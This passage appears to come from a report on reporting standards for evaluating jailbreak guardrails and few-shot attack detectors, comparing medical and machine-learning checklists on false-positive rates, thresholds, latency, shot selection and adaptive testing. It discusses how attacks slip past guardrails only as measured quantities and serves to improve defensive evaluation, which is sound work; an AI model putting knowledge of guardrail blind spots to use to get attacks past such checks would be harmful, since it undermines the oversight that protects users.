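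Another item covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The equivalent for a detector is an acceptance rule, such as an FPR below 0.1% on last week's traffic and a TPR of at least 80% on every known attack family. STREAM also covers what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether the developers registered those conditions in advance. Registering each test would be impractical for developers who update a detector within a day, as Sangfor does, but they could publish one acceptance rule and apply it to every update.

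McCaslin and colleagues also say that developers can leave dangerous information out of the public report, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement about it. For a few-shot detector, the third party could inspect the shots, the threshold and any successful attacks. The public report would still give the number of shots, their source and the results.

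### Security, efficiency and utility

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, observe that most evaluations concentrate on blocking attacks and often neglect computing costs and mistaken refusals. Their framework measures all three:

- Security is the attack success rate of the whole system, together with the share of attacks that get past the guardrail.
- Efficiency is the extra delay and the extra memory that the guardrail needs.
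- Utility is the FPR on benign queries.

Reports should include both the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and the attack success rate, because the model may refuse some of the attacks that the guardrail misses. Developers need the first measure to improve the guardrail, while the second describes what an attacker would achieve.

For guardrails that check the model's answers, the share that gets past can be measured against all attacks or only against harmful answers. If a model gives 20 harmful answers to 100 attacks and the guardrail misses five of them, the share is 5% of attacks or 25% of harmful answers. Wang and colleagues define it as the proportion of "instances" in which the guardrail fails to detect harmful content, which could mean either. A report should state which denominator it uses.

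The framework includes efficiency measures that the medical checklist lacks. However, an average delay can hide the worst cases. If a fast probe adds 0.02 seconds to every request and sends 5% of them to a classifier that takes another two seconds, the average delay is 0.12 seconds, but one request in twenty is delayed by more than two seconds.

The utility measure needs the most additional detail. Its definition covers benign queries in general but doesn't specify which queries to use or require the same FPR for every guardrail. Under this framework, two teams could both report a 1% FPR, one measured on requests for recipes and the other on questions from virologists.

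### Gaps in the existing standards

The table compares these standards on seven points that matter for a few-shot detector. "Partly" means a general item would cover the point if the author read it broadly.

| | STARD 2015 | REFORMS | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL limitations rule | STREAM | Guardrail survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR and its population | yes | partly | no | no | no | partly |
| Choice of threshold | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | no |
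| Baselines | partly | yes | no | no | yes | partly |
| Uncertainty | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Number and choice of shots | partly | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Adaptive testing | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Limitations | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |

Some entries are matters of judgement. REFORMS covers the population thoroughly but lets authors choose their own measures, so a paper could comply without reporting an FPR. STREAM's baseline is normally human performance, or another comparison if that isn't feasible, whereas a detector needs to be compared with a simpler one. The survey compares a guarded model with an unguarded one, but only to measure cost.

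STARD and REFORMS together cover every row except adaptive testing, which developers could take from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 checklist for research on defences. But the three documents contain more than 60 items between them, and combining them is a lot to expect of someone who has to update a filter within a day. Much of the material on patients would also not apply.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

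Evidence from medicine suggests that checklists improve reporting modestly. The original STARD checklist had 25 items, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies included 1.4 more items on average after its publication (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). Some of that gain may have had other causes, since journals could have been raising their standards anyway. Bossuyt and colleagues conclude that a checklist alone is not enough and call for writing aids, tools for reviewers and training.

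Adherence to the newer version is also incomplete. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, or 66%. Only five of the studies cited STARD in their methods. Nearly all 74 reported the first seven items, such as the study's aims and eligibility criteria. On average, they reported only about 56% of the other 23, which include the threshold, the table of counts and the confidence intervals. A high overall score could therefore come largely from the easy items.

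Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce them. The share rose to over 75% in 2019, when the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including these materials. Other changes between the two years may explain part of the rise. It is also easier for a reviewer to verify that code was shared than to verify that benign prompts resemble live traffic.

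The main objection to checklists is that authors will tick the boxes without doing the work. Kapoor and colleagues cite 1,792 papers in biomedical journals whose authors promised to share their data on request. For 1,669 of those papers (93%), the authors did not. Similarly, researchers could answer "yes" to the NeurIPS question on limitations because their detector paper contains the sentence "adaptive attacks are left to future work".

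The checklist item on error bars is just as easy to satisfy. A developer could train a detector five times on the same ten shots, report the small variation between runs and answer "yes". Those error bars would not measure how much the TPR depends on the choice of shots or test prompts. However, the NeurIPS guidance requires authors to say what the bars capture, so a careful reviewer could notice the problem.

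In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) objects to how the statistics question has grown. In 2021 it was a single line about error bars, which he considered reasonable because many machine-learning methods involve randomness and some give unstable results. He calls the later additions on statistical significance "statistics creep" and sees them as one research culture imposing its habits on a more successful one. Uncertainty in a detector's FPR still matters in practice because it affects how many mistaken flags an operator should be ready to handle, even if a formal significance test may add little when one method plainly beats another on a large benchmark.

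Publishing checklists makes empty answers riskier for authors. Completed ACL checklists have appeared as appendices to accepted papers since 2025, as *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced, and ACL Rolling Review can reject a submission for misleading answers. NeurIPS tries to make honest answers safer by telling reviewers, in its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection and that authors who are open about limitations should generally benefit.

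A yes-or-no question such as "Did you report the false-positive rate?" is easy to answer with a yes. Blanks for the number of benign prompts, their source and how many the detector flagged are much harder to fill in without having run the test.
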